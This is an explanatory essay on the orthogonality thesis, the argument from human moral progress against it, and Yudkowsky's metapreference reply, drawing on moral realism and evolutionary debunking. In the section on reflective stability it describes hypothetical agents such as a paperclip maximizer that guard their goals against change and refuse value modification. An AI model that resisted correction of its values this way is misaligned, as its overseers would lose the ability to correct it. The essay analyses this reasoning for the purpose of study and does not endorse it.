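# Would an Intelligent AI Improve Its Values as Humans Have? The Moral-Progress Objection to the Orthogonality Thesis and Yudkowsky's Reply

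## What is the objection, and what does human moral change show?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still care about nothing that humans value. A common objection starts from history. People once kept slaves and burned cats alive for entertainment, and most of their descendants now find both appalling. If thinking produced that improvement, the objection goes, a more intelligent mind should think better and end up with better values too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, replies that people revise their values by standards they already hold, and that an arbitrary AI would lack those standards.

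### The thesis and its two forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and final goals as two perpendicular axes on a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. He used "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His deliberately odd examples include an agent that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi forever, and one that maximizes the number of paperclips. The paperclip maximizer, which became the stock example, is an imagined agent that chooses whatever action leads to the most paperclips, including changes to itself. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

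The argument depends heavily on that definition of intelligence. Bostrom takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit the example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly. An AI's planning is what makes it dangerous, so an objector would have to show both that a fully rational AI would reject the goal of making paperclips and that an AI without the kind of rationality Parfit has in mind would plan badly.

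Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, because that goal is tractable. The strong claim is that such an agent also needs no special defect or complication beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.

The argument for the strong form compares an agent that wants paperclips with humans bribed to make them. Suppose aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still grow food in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without being paid. The strong form would be false if that agent had to be kept from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and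 if this made it less capable than the bribed humans.

Both forms are claims about what is possible, not predictions about the AIs people will build. Neither implies moral relativism, since the possibility of a paperclip maximizer is not a reason to value paperclips.

### The objection in premises

Opposed to the thesis is the inevitability claim, that every sufficiently capable AI will end up with some particular goal. Arbital's example is an AI built to make paperclips that reflects on this goal, rejects it as stupid and comes to value all sapient life. Human moral history is a natural reason for believing something of the kind:

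1. Humans have changed their values.
2. The changes were improvements.
3. Reflection and intelligence produced the improvements.
4. A more intelligent AI would reflect at least as well as humans do.
5. So its values would improve too.

How much the objection threatens the orthogonality thesis depends on how strong its conclusion is. If all sufficiently capable AIs improve their values, both forms of the thesis are false, because a highly capable paperclip maximizer could not exist for long. If a capable AI can keep a bad goal only when something blocks or damages its reflection, the strong form is false but the weak form could still be true. The weakest conclusion is that capable AIs tend to improve their values, given how people are likely to build them. This contradicts neither form, but it matters a great deal for forecasts, because someone could accept the whole thesis and still expect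 things to go well.

Human moral history can't establish the strongest reading of the objection, whatever that history shows, because it covers only one species. Bostrom illustrates this with Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different but had nearly identical brains. Humans are all similar compared with the range of possible minds, so a trend among them is weak evidence about other minds.

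Michele Campolo (2023) gives a fairly careful version of the objection in *Free agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He sketches an agent that starts with its designer's evaluation of which states of the world are better. It learns to reason much as it learns to act, and its reasoning can then change that evaluation. Campolo expects such agents to become moral in roughly the way humans do, if their environment is rich enough to prompt the right questions. He cites the trend of moral progress on Earth, which he calls "far from being a random walk", as evidence against the idea that the values of intelligent agents are "completely arbitrary".

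Campolo does not refute orthogonality, though. He calls the "completely arbitrary" view a strawman, but grants that a repaired version, on which it is possible to create an intelligent agent with any given goal, is hard to refute. He also rejects the simple opposite view, that more intelligence always brings better behavior, because many clever people have done atrocious things. He suggests that in certain kinds of agent, some other property, overlapping with intelligence and closer to wisdom, might tend to increase along with intelligence.

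Campolo made a stronger claim in the title of an August 2025 post, *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*. That claim is still compatible with the weak form if a highly intelligent agent need not be conscious.

### What the end of slavery shows

Human values about slavery clearly changed, but it is less clear why. *Value evolution*, another LessWrong post, proposes that people adopt a moral advance when it becomes profitable for those in power. On this account, the northern United States had a short growing season, so hiring workers when needed cost less than keeping slaves all year. The post adds that northern industry had a political quarrel with the slave states, and that new farm machinery was making slavery uneconomical.

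Commenters on the post disputed much of this. Machines did not pick cotton widely until the mid-twentieth century. Factories can use labor year-round, so by the same logic industrialization should have made northerners more supportive of slavery. Most of the tropical colonies in the New World abolished slavery well before the United States did in 1865, which is hard to explain with a theory based on cold winters. The large campaigns against slavery in the English-speaking world were also mostly religious, led by Quakers and evangelicals. Pennsylvania took legal steps against slavery in 1780, Upper Canada in 1793 and the British Empire in 1833.

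A forum argument can't replace a historian's account, but this one weakens the crude economic explanation. It doesn't show that reflection alone ended slavery. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in its New World colonies only after an uprising by the enslaved people of Haiti in 1791. Napoleon restored it by force, and France had to abolish it again in 1848.

"Reflection" also covers different processes, which support the objection to very different degrees. Some moral change comes from correcting a factual mistake. Suppose people have always held that anyone with a mind and emotional life as rich as their own deserves equal treatment, and then they learn that the members of a group they had excluded have minds and emotional lives that rich. Their factual beliefs have become more accurate, but their values haven't changed. To the extent that abolition worked this way, it was progress with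 a clear direction, and a smarter AI would presumably make the same factual correction sooner. But a paperclip maximizer could learn every truth about enslaved people and use that knowledge only to predict them better.

Consistency is another candidate. A slaveholder who proclaims that liberty is everyone's right is being inconsistent. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about moral progress (discussed below) proposed that people might now have fewer circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. He conceded that finding a circle doesn't tell anyone which preference to reverse. Likewise, the slaveholder can become consistent either by freeing his slaves or by deciding that liberty was never meant for everyone, so something besides consistency has to settle which he does.

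The objection depends on a change in final values, as when someone who cared nothing for the freedom of strangers comes to want it for its own sake. Only that kind of change would make a paperclip maximizer abandon its goal, and it's also the hardest kind to establish. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final values drift, and he suggests that this might often be because they don't know precisely what those values are. If he's right, some apparent changes in final values were people discovering what they had cared about all along. A paperclip maximizer, as usually described, has no such uncertainty, and it would have reason to protect its goal from change.

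Other moral changes owe little to anyone's thinking. Prosperity makes it easier to act on moral concerns that people already have. Conquerors impose their morals on the conquered, and the enslaved revolt. These causes may explain a good part of the history, but they give no reason to expect a mind's values to improve merely because it is intelligent. An AI more powerful than everyone around it would also face very little of this pressure.

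Abolition surely involved all of these, though the forum exchange can't show how much each contributed. So the premise that reflection produced the improvement is partly true, but the correction of factual errors, its best-supported part, helps the objection least.

### Progress or a random walk?

In his dialogue *Is Morality Preference?*, Yudkowsky raises a problem with the premise that the changes were improvements. One character, Obert, believes in moral progress and points to free speech, democracy and the end of slavery. Another, Subhan, replies that Obert is only measuring how far the past differs from the present. Yudkowsky (2008) sums up the challenge in *Whither Moral Progress?* by saying that even a random walk would give the appearance of inevitable progress on that measure.

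A random walk shows why. Suppose a society's values are a point in a space of many dimensions, and each year for 10,000 years the point moves one unit in a random direction. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between its position in year *t* and its final position is the square root of the number of steps left, √(10,000 − *t*). That distance is about 100 units in year 0, 50 in year 7,500 and 10 in year 9,900. To an observer at the end, the society's values would seem to have been approaching their present position all along, even though every step was random. An observer in year 5,000 would have seen the same steady approach to the point's position in that year.

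So the fact that our ancestors disagreed with us more the further back one looks can't count as evidence against the idea that human values wandered at random, though none of this is evidence for that idea.

One reply is that people don't regard their present values as the best possible. Yudkowsky tests this by asking whether he can imagine someone morally wiser than himself, who knows that a particular thing he believes is right is actually wrong, and he finds that he can. He is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, and can easily imagine a future civilization that counts them as people and condemns the present one for how it let them die. But he doesn't think this answers Subhan, because someone could still be misreading a chart of shrinking differences and predicting, absurdly, that "the future will be even less different from the present than the present."

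Naming a direction of moral progress helps little. If progress means that people help each other more, then a world in which everyone helps everyone all the time is the best possible by definition, but it's far from obvious that it would be. If progress means more democracy, someone must first have thought of democracy without already knowing that it was the goal. Yudkowsky therefore asks for evidence of a direction that doesn't come from simply listing present-day ideals, and for an explanation of how people acquire a moral ideal they lacked.

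A commenter on the essay suggested a test that meets at least half of this demand: counting how often moral judgments that changed early in history have since flipped back. A true random walk should produce more reversals than a process with a direction, even a noisy one. The test doesn't require assuming that present values are right. French colonial slavery would count as one reversal, since Napoleon restored it before it was abolished for good. But that is a single case, and nobody in the thread carried out the count. Even a clear result would establish only a direction, since growing wealth could push values steadily one way without making them better.

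*Value evolution* takes the skepticism further, arguing that no evidence could ever show that morals have improved, because a society that thought another set of values superior would already have adopted it. This seems too strong. Commenters pointed out that many past societies believed in moral decline, as in the Greek myth of the Ages of Man. The reply was that such people may have thought their ancestors lived up to shared standards more faithfully, not that their ancestors had better standards. That distinction is fair, but the argument still fails for individuals, who can suspect that their values are mistaken before they know what to replace them with. Yudkowsky's uncertainty about chimpanzees is an example.

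In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses "progress" to mean changes that a person would count as progress for a good reason, such as better knowledge or reasoning, rather than whatever changes the future brings. He calls himself a "quasi-realist", meaning that he doesn't think morality is objective but cares a great deal about what a version of himself who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices now. He compares this to taste in art, which he considers subjective, though he still finds it meaningful to talk about great art. His main example is growing acceptance of homosexuality, a change that most readers will recognize as progress. He admits that he has no further argument for anyone who dismisses it as random.

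This distinguishes moral progress from a random walk, because "better" no longer means "closer to present values". It doesn't show that history as a whole has a trend, and Karnofsky doesn't claim that it does. It also creates a problem for the objection. If improvement is whatever the one doing the reflecting would endorse for good reasons, then an AI's values could improve by its own standards, for example if a paperclip maximizer adopted a more accurate definition of a paperclip, without getting any closer to human values.

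## How does Yudkowsky's metapreference reply work?

Yudkowsky accepts that people have improved their values partly by thinking about them. He replies that a person who decides that slavery is wrong judges it by other values, such as fairness or sympathy, and by human standards for what makes a moral argument good. In his view, an AI could reason far better than any human and have none of these values or standards. Such a standard can be called a "metapreference", meaning a preference by which an agent judges and revises its own preferences.

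Yudkowsky set out the argument in *The Meaning of Right* (2008) without using the term "metapreference", and Arbital's entry on orthogonality makes a version of it, also without the term. The term appears in *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a footnote, the page grants that it can make sense to tell a human "you are valuing the wrong things", because humans have a "meta-preference framework" that the speaker may largely share. The same criticism would not sway an AI that wants only tiny titanium cubes.

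### Judging values by other values

Yudkowsky starts with how people ordinarily justify actions. Suppose a child is on the railroad tracks, and pressing a button pulls a string that flips a switch that stops the train. If saving the child is right, then other things equal, so is pressing the button. Someone who keeps asking "why?" goes from the button to the string, the switch and the child, and eventually reaches something people value for its own sake. People then go on to argue about general rules, such as whether every child's life matters, and then about where those rules came from.

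This can make it seem that all moral beliefs might be as mistaken as the old acceptance of slavery, and Yudkowsky once found that plausible. He now thinks that even a person who claims to know nothing about morality will reject "do whatever Emperor Ming says" as a full account of it, and that rejecting it requires some standard. The demand that moral beliefs have a justification is itself such a standard.

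Yudkowsky identifies what a person means by "right" with an enormous computation that nobody can write down. The computation covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them. He adds that what counts as an argument "is also built into the rightness-function."

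A person can criticize any part of this computation using the other parts. Yudkowsky imagines someone who says that their disgust at interracial marriage is a moral intuition. He replies that no general rule requires people to obey their intuitions. The person can weigh the disgust against another part of human morality, the thought that a marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody, and reject the disgust.

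On this account, to the extent that reflection ended slavery, people used most of their morality to correct one part of it. A change counts as progress if it brings people closer to what they would believe after hearing all the arguments. The random-walk challenge depends on a different measure, closeness to present values.

Yudkowsky uses "right" as the name of one particular computation, which stays the same whatever happens to his brain. If "right" instead meant whatever a person currently wants, a pill that made someone want to kill people would make killing right. On Yudkowsky's account, he might kill people after taking the pill, but he wouldn't be doing what is right. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition* compares this to a pill that changes how many apples someone thinks are on a table without changing how many there are.

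The weak point in the objection is therefore the premise that a more intelligent AI would reflect at least as well as humans do. Such an AI could be much better at finding contradictions and factual errors without treating a slave's wish for freedom as a reason to free them.

### Why an argument can't supply the missing standards

An objector could answer that a good enough moral argument would give the AI whatever standards it lacked. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky traces this hope to the idea that a reasonable ghost inside the machine reads the program and can overrule it. No such ghost exists, and if an AI reviews its own code, it does so by running other code.

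Yudkowsky imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts some argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. At the right moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. So for any argument, some possible mind rejects it. He concludes that being compelling is a property of minds, not of arguments.

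This supports only the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. Under the strong form, a paperclip maximizer needs no special defect, and a grey man is such a defect. The same method would produce a mind that rejects arithmetic, a comparison that matters to moral realists.

*Created Already In Motion*, from the same summer, gives a better reason. It starts from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a Tortoise accepts some premises and agrees that a conclusion follows from them, but won't draw the conclusion. More premises don't help, because the Tortoise lacks the process of inferring, which is not itself a belief.

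Yudkowsky then applies the point to action, using the made-up word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling them off is fuzzle, and it believes that a toddler is on the tracks. It won't act on these beliefs unless it also has a process that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to its action system. Proving to it that minds with this process are more fuzzle than minds without it won't make it adopt the process, unless it already replaces its own code with code that it believes to be more fuzzle.

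That last step is a short version of the metapreference reply. Humans have something like the required process, but it is weak. A person who becomes convinced that a better person would care about strangers may try to care about them. A paperclip maximizer could accept the same proof and have no tendency to rewrite itself.

One commenter objected that all of a mind's choices go to its action system, so "fuzzle" as described covers every choice, not just moral ones. The commenter seems right about the word, but the argument requires only that different minds can act on different labels.

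### The same objection one level up

The objector can grant that a paperclip maximizer ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips and still ask why such an intelligent agent doesn't notice that the human ranking is better justified. In Arbital's answer, calling the human ranking, V, better justified than the paperclip ranking means using a second ranking, W, which ranks rankings. Saying that the maximizer has its own version of W and is equally attached to it would suggest that the maximizer and its critics disagree about what is justified. The objector could then ask the same question about W.

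The better answer is that when the maximizer considers new code for itself, it works out how many paperclips would result from running that code, and computes neither V nor W. This is a question of fact, which the maximizer can answer as well as anyone. It does not ask what is justified at any level, so it never has to get that question wrong.

For the same reason, the paperclip maximizer's behavior is no evidence about morality. Someone who watched it rewrite itself into a better maximizer would learn which programs lead to the most paperclips, but not whether kindness is better justified than paperclips. The maximizer would behave the same way even if kindness were better justified.

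The supplement to the 2025 book includes a variation in the form of a dialogue between two birds, whose species finds it deeply "correct" to have a prime number of stones in a nest. One bird is sure that aliens without a sense of humor would add one once they could edit themselves, and would correct their nests as well, since this would take almost no effort. The other replies that the aliens might well want to grow and add new goals, but asks why they would pick those particular changes, since being easy to make is a reason to make a change only for someone who wants it at least a little.

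This is a more realistic picture than the paperclip maximizer, because the aliens have metapreferences and use them.

### Why the agent would resist the change

A paperclip maximizer has no reason to adopt human values, and it also has a reason not to. Arbital explains this with an example in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill some after taking it. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to start caring about sapient life, because its future self would then make fewer paperclips.

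An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it would preserve that feature when free to rewrite itself or build a successor. Arbital's *Reflective stability* points out that this takes more than approving of oneself. For example, an agent that is content with any plan expected to produce at least 1,000 paperclips would approve of building another agent like itself. But it would also approve of building a paperclip maximizer, which would easily meet the target, so it isn't stable.

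Gandhi and the paperclip maximizer have very different goals, but both are stable. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* is named for the general idea, a property that can vary between agents, where an agent with any one version of it would choose to keep that version. Self-improvement therefore won't correct such a property. An AI that had trouble with general relativity, or crashed on seeing a picture of a dolphin, would probably fix these faults as it got smarter, because they would get in the way of its goals. A paperclip maximizer has no such reason to change its goal, because wanting paperclips doesn't hinder it from making them.

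The Gandhi case is only a thought experiment, and it assumes an agent that judges every change to itself by its present goal. Agents not built around a fixed goal may behave differently. There is also some mathematical support. According to Arbital, researchers had by early 2017 specified fully reflective agents that were stable in this sense, and all the specifications left the choice of goal open. But these agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered, so this work is far from showing that realistic machines would be stable too.

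Arbital reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave significant probability to only some goals being stable in powerful AIs with realistic limits. That would count against orthogonality, but it wouldn't help the objector, since Christiano thought that human-friendly goals might be among the unstable ones.

An AI could still improve its values by human standards. A commenter on Arbital's page suggested building an AI that defers to what humans would judge after reflection. Such an AI would have a metapreference that pointed it toward human values, but its designers would have to build in that metapreference and make sure it worked.

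### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

The example below uses invented numbers to show how much an agent's choice of goal depends on the standard it uses to judge goals. Each agent scores its present goal and some alternatives, then adopts the one with the best score. The slaveholder starts out believing that everyone has a right to liberty, which is inconsistent with owning slaves.

| Agent | Standard | Present goal | Alternatives | Choice |
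|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human slaveholder | Consistency plus fairness, each out of 10 | Keep slaves and believe in liberty for all: 1 + 2 = 3 | Keep slaves and deny that liberty is for all: 9 + 1 = 10. Free the slaves: 9 + 9 = 18 | Free the slaves |
| Paperclip maximizer | Expected paperclips | Paperclips: 1 billion | Half paperclips, half human welfare: 600 million. Human welfare only: 1 million | Keep the goal |
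| Simplicity-seeker | Fewest bits needed to describe the goal | Paperclips and staples, in proportions that vary by weekday: 900 | Human values: 1 million. Paperclips: 500. Keep one switch on: 20 | Keep one switch on |

The slaveholder's two consistent options tie at 9 before fairness is counted. He might also care about his own wealth, which scores 9 if he keeps his slaves and 2 if he frees them. With fairness and wealth both counted, freeing them wins by only 20 to 19, and if wealth counts double, keeping them wins by 28 to 22. So having human standards doesn't guarantee that he frees them, because the result also depends on how he weights those standards.

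The paperclip maximizer would change its knowledge or even its values if it expected the change to produce more paperclips. It would learn more physics if that raised its expected output to 5 billion paperclips, and it would adopt human values if someone credibly promised it 10 billion for doing so.

The simplicity-seeker is the most important case for the objection because it does reflect on its goals and change them. It could look back on its history and see steady improvement. But it would rank human values, which Yudkowsky thinks are very complicated, as its worst option, and it would have given them up if it had started with them. Knowing that an AI revises its values through reasoning therefore does little to predict which values it will end up with, unless one also knows the standard it uses to revise them.

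### Would humans agree with each other?

Yudkowsky wants human moral progress to continue. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, he and Soares say that locking civilization into 21st-century values forever would be dystopian. But if progress is relative to a computation in people's heads, it matters whether different people have the same computation.

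In *The Meaning of Right* he hopes they mostly do, because humans share a psychology. If three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it, the idea of taking a third each will occur to all of them. People who argue about right and wrong are comparing rough approximations to what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Those final beliefs might be much closer than the present argument suggests, though they might not be. He doesn't extend the hope to psychopaths. If one of the three insists on the whole pie, the others may never persuade him, but Yudkowsky would still say that fairness means a third each.

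Critics on LessWrong replied that Yudkowsky had assumed this convergence without arguing for it. A defender pointed to his essay on the psychological unity of humankind. Another commenter answered that whether humans in particular would converge is an empirical question, and that some of the essays cited in Yudkowsky's defense address only the claim that rational agents in general need not converge. The critics seem to have the stronger argument. A shared psychology makes some agreement likely, but small differences in how people weigh their values could still lead them to different conclusions, as they do for the slaveholder above.

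There may also be no single answer for one person. *On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. A paperclip maximizer with its goal written in its code needs no idealizing, since one can read the code. Human values are a jumble, and the result of idealizing them depends on how one tidies them up. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. It is unclear whether this version of him sees something precious or has gone wrong.

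A more everyday case is a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but would be glad of the change afterwards and think of it as insight. Carlsmith doubts that anything settles which it is except the person's decision about which changes to trust.

Yudkowsky's theory addresses this problem, on Arbital's account, by including in the computation conditions that people would endorse for telling valid arguments from things that merely change their minds, such as a spinning pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. But people may disagree about those conditions too, and wanting to be coherent doesn't determine which ones to adopt. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of someone who values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is just disordered kinetic energy.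 They could stop valuing warmth or start valuing that kinetic energy. Either choice would leave them consistent, with no wish to change again. So a confused human has, to a lesser degree, the same freedom that lets a paperclip maximizer keep its goal.

A commenter on Campolo's *Free agents* asked whether a society of only high-functioning sociopaths would progress toward liberalism, and leaned toward no. He recalled stories of people trying to teach sociopaths to care about others. In those stories, the sociopaths came to understand ordinary values better and used that understanding to manipulate people. Campolo replied that he expects some convergence among reflecting agents but doesn't know how much, or from which starting points.

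The stories are secondhand, so this is mostly a thought experiment, though a good one. Sociopaths are human and can be very intelligent. If removing a few ordinary human concerns is enough to stop reflection from leading to human morality, then an AI that never had those concerns is unlikely to get there. The example also raises a problem for Yudkowsky. He limits his hope to "neurologically intact" people, but another LessWrong commenter pointed out that psychopathy may be a stable evolutionary strategy rather than a malfunction. In that case, it would be hard to justify excluding psychopaths except on the ground that they disagree. If a slaveholder's values still favored slavery after a million years of thought, Yudkowsky could call slavery wrong, but he couldn't call it a mistake by the slaveholder's own standards.

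## Can moral realists answer that reflection discovers moral truth?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. A realist can accept Yudkowsky's point that people judge their values by inherited standards and still hold that reflection discovers moral truth. Mathematicians also start from inherited habits of thought, yet they find truths that don't depend on those habits. If morality is similar, an AI that was good at finding things out could improve its values without human metapreferences.

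This answer combines three claims:

1. Truth: there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Discovery: a sufficiently intelligent mind will find them, as it finds mathematical truths.
3. Motivation: a mind that finds them will act on them.

The metapreference reply is mainly an argument against the motivation claim. A paperclip maximizer could learn every moral truth and still choose whatever leads to the most paperclips. So a realist who rejects the motivation claim can accept the orthogonality thesis and hold that the maximizer knows its actions are wrong but has no motivation to act differently.

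A realist can also accept the orthogonality thesis by giving up the claim that reflection discovers moral truth. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays may be reasoning flawlessly from a crazy starting point. Perhaps there are many coherent systems of values, and reasoning only takes each mind to the nearest one. If nothing distinguishes the true system from the others, most minds will never reach it.

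In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends orthogonality without taking a position on moral realism, because nobody can currently settle that question by observation. He notes that the prospect of killing people doesn't stop a cruise missile from detonating, and asks whether it would stop an extremely smart bomb. He also reports Bostrom's view that the thesis doesn't depend on the Humean theory of motivation, according to which beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them.

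Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that moral truths exist, a 70 percent chance that AIs would find them if they exist, and a 50 percent chance that AIs would be motivated by them if they found them. The realist's whole answer then has a 28 percent chance of being right, which is too high to ignore but far too low to rely on.

### Would a more intelligent mind find moral truths?

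The simplest argument that reflection discovers moral truth is that intelligence is general. An AI able to take over the world would surely know calculus and that there can't be a married bachelor. Since it would be good at finding truths that aren't about physical objects, it would be strange if it couldn't find moral truths too. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer proves little, because people can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who rejects evolution, and they don't expect a superintelligence to do that.

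The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a related worry about the usual story, in which the AI masters human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. He grants that this is possible but denies that it's trivial. This is a good reason not to treat orthogonality as obvious. But the AI could examine its goal, correctly conclude that the goal is morally worthless, and go on making paperclips. To rule this out, the realist must also claim that recognizing a moral truth would motivate the AI to act on it.

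In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) offers historical evidence that people discover moral truths. By "liberalism" he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. He argues that societies have moved toward it on almost every issue. In primitive societies, other humans caused an estimated 10 to 30 percent of deaths. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Every country has outlawed slavery.

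Huemer concludes that liberalism spread because it is correct, since he thinks rival explanations fail. Genetic change is much too slow to explain the end of racist laws in the United States, which lasted until the 1960s. Local causes explain too little. Lincoln freed slaves partly to help win a war, but that doesn't explain why slavery ended everywhere else. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, but votes for women and the decline of torture would each need another explanation. Huemer finds it too great a coincidence that all these separate causes pushed in the same direction.

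His mechanism requires only small moral insights. In each generation, a few people notice some of their society's moral errors. They tend to be more reflective and influential than average, so they change their society's views a little. For example, John Locke argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted his position, they could more easily see that they should tolerate atheists too.

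Agreement among many societies is better evidence that moral change has a direction than a difference between past and present. Isolated societies that changed at random wouldn't have ended up in roughly the same place. But empires, trade and printing spread the same ideas and pressures around the world, so the agreement reflects far fewer independent discoveries than there are countries.

Huemer also seems too quick to dismiss prosperity as an explanation for liberal values. He considers a gene that makes people liberal when they are secure, and objects that it is unclear why natural selection would have favored one, and that wealthy aristocrats were rarely liberal. But security could make people more liberal as a side effect that natural selection never favored. Aristocrats who lived off other people's labor are also a poor guide to what happens when a whole society grows rich.

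In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer (2023) agrees that societies tend to improve morally but denies that moral facts are needed to explain this. On his account, larger groups, new technology, better information, social movements and experiments in living produce improvements, which institutions then preserve. He also thinks people across cultures and periods have nearly always agreed on the most basic values, so there was no slow convergence from deep disagreement for realism to explain.

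That last argument seems too strong. Aristotle and a modern opponent of slavery may share many basic values, but Aristotle thought it just to wage war to capture slaves. Huemer can reply that he wants to explain why that view has nearly disappeared. Sauer's account of institutions is a bigger problem for the objection to orthogonality. If moral progress happens mainly in institutions rather than individual minds, making a single mind more intelligent might produce very little of it.

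Even if Huemer is right about history, his explanation depends on a premise about human motivation. He argues that slavery's injustice made abolition predictable, without physically causing it, because people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, slavery is seriously unjust, and people tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust. The last premise is the one about motivation, and it covers only humans. An AI could have equally accurate moral beliefs and no tendency to act on them.

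### The evolutionary challenge

Evolutionary debunking is the argument that being shaped by natural selection does not make a moral belief likely to be true. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains the idea with an example based on the philosopher Richard Joyce's work. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

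In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) argues that natural selection has had an enormous, though indirect, influence on human values. People who cared about their own survival and their children's left more descendants. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel a strong pull to kill other men's children, and their considered moral views would probably differ too. Street then asks how this influence relates to the moral truths that realists believe in.

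If the evolutionary pressures that shaped human values have no relation to moral truth, trusting those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You would arrive only by luck. The realist can say instead that selection favored ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street replies that there is a simpler explanation. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children had more surviving children because they cared for them, whether or not the thought was true. This also explains why people tend to favor their own group, even though many of them now think this is wrong.

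Moral realists can answer that reflection corrects the errors in the values people start with. Street responds that people can only test some of their value judgments against others, so if all the judgments they start with are unreliable, reflection is unreliable too. This is close to the metapreference reply, but Street applies it to humans and concludes that if realism were true, they would have no reason to think that their own moral conclusions were correct.

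Realists have several replies. Huemer welcomes much of the debunking because it discredits the illiberal values he rejects. Natural selection easily explains pride in conquest and contempt for outsiders, but it less easily explains the belief that strangers are moral equals. Dale and Saad cite a similar argument by the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who think evolutionary explanations undermine egoism but not universal benevolence. Street could answer that people reached these impartial values by extending an inherited sympathy or sense of fairness to outsiders. It is hard to tell from history whether they used a separate power of reason or only set one part of their inheritance against another.

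Others defend the options that Street rules out. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral truth all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true, and the other side if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge.

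*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy class, sets out the common reply that the argument proves too much. Evolution also shaped human judgments about what counts as a good reason to believe something. If evolutionary influence defeats realism about reasons for action, it seems to defeat realism about reasons for belief too. What the evidence supports would then depend on our attitudes, which is much harder to accept than the same claim about reasons for action. But the parallel is imperfect. Creatures that misjudge the evidence about predators are more likely to be eaten, so selection can keep such judgments roughly accurate, whereas there is no equally clear penalty for being wrong about an independent moral truth.

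Street's argument doesn't threaten Yudkowsky's theory, which treats "right" as a fixed name for a particular human computation. She would count such a theory as antirealist. Another species could fix its own word to its own values, and the two species would then mean different things by their words, without either being mistaken. Realists want to say that the paperclip maximizer is missing something, and Yudkowsky's theory doesn't support that claim.

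An AI could also come across debunking arguments itself. Dale and Saad think a capable AI might change its values in response, even if the arguments were unsound. For example, developers might train a system to give up a bias toward its creators' species because the bias comes from tribal instincts. The system might then reason that special concern for friends and family has the same origin, and give that up too. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the arguments, since a capable system would probably find or reinvent them.

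So the objection is right that reasoning might change an AI's values, perhaps drastically, but this is no reason to expect the changes to be improvements. Debunking also works only on an agent that thinks its values could be unjustified. A paperclip maximizer that learned its goal came from a typing error would have no moral belief to withdraw.

### Is rejecting morality like rejecting arithmetic?

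The realist can still compare morality to mathematics. Even if some possible mind rejects every moral argument, some possible mind also believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is arbitrary, or that a superintelligence is likely to get it wrong.

Arbital concedes part of this. The number of possible minds supports "some mind wants paperclips" no better than it supports "some mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5". The same is true of the argument that a mind with different internal causes could judge differently, since every judgment has a cause. Even if both arguments hold, such minds might be weak, badly flawed or very hard to build.

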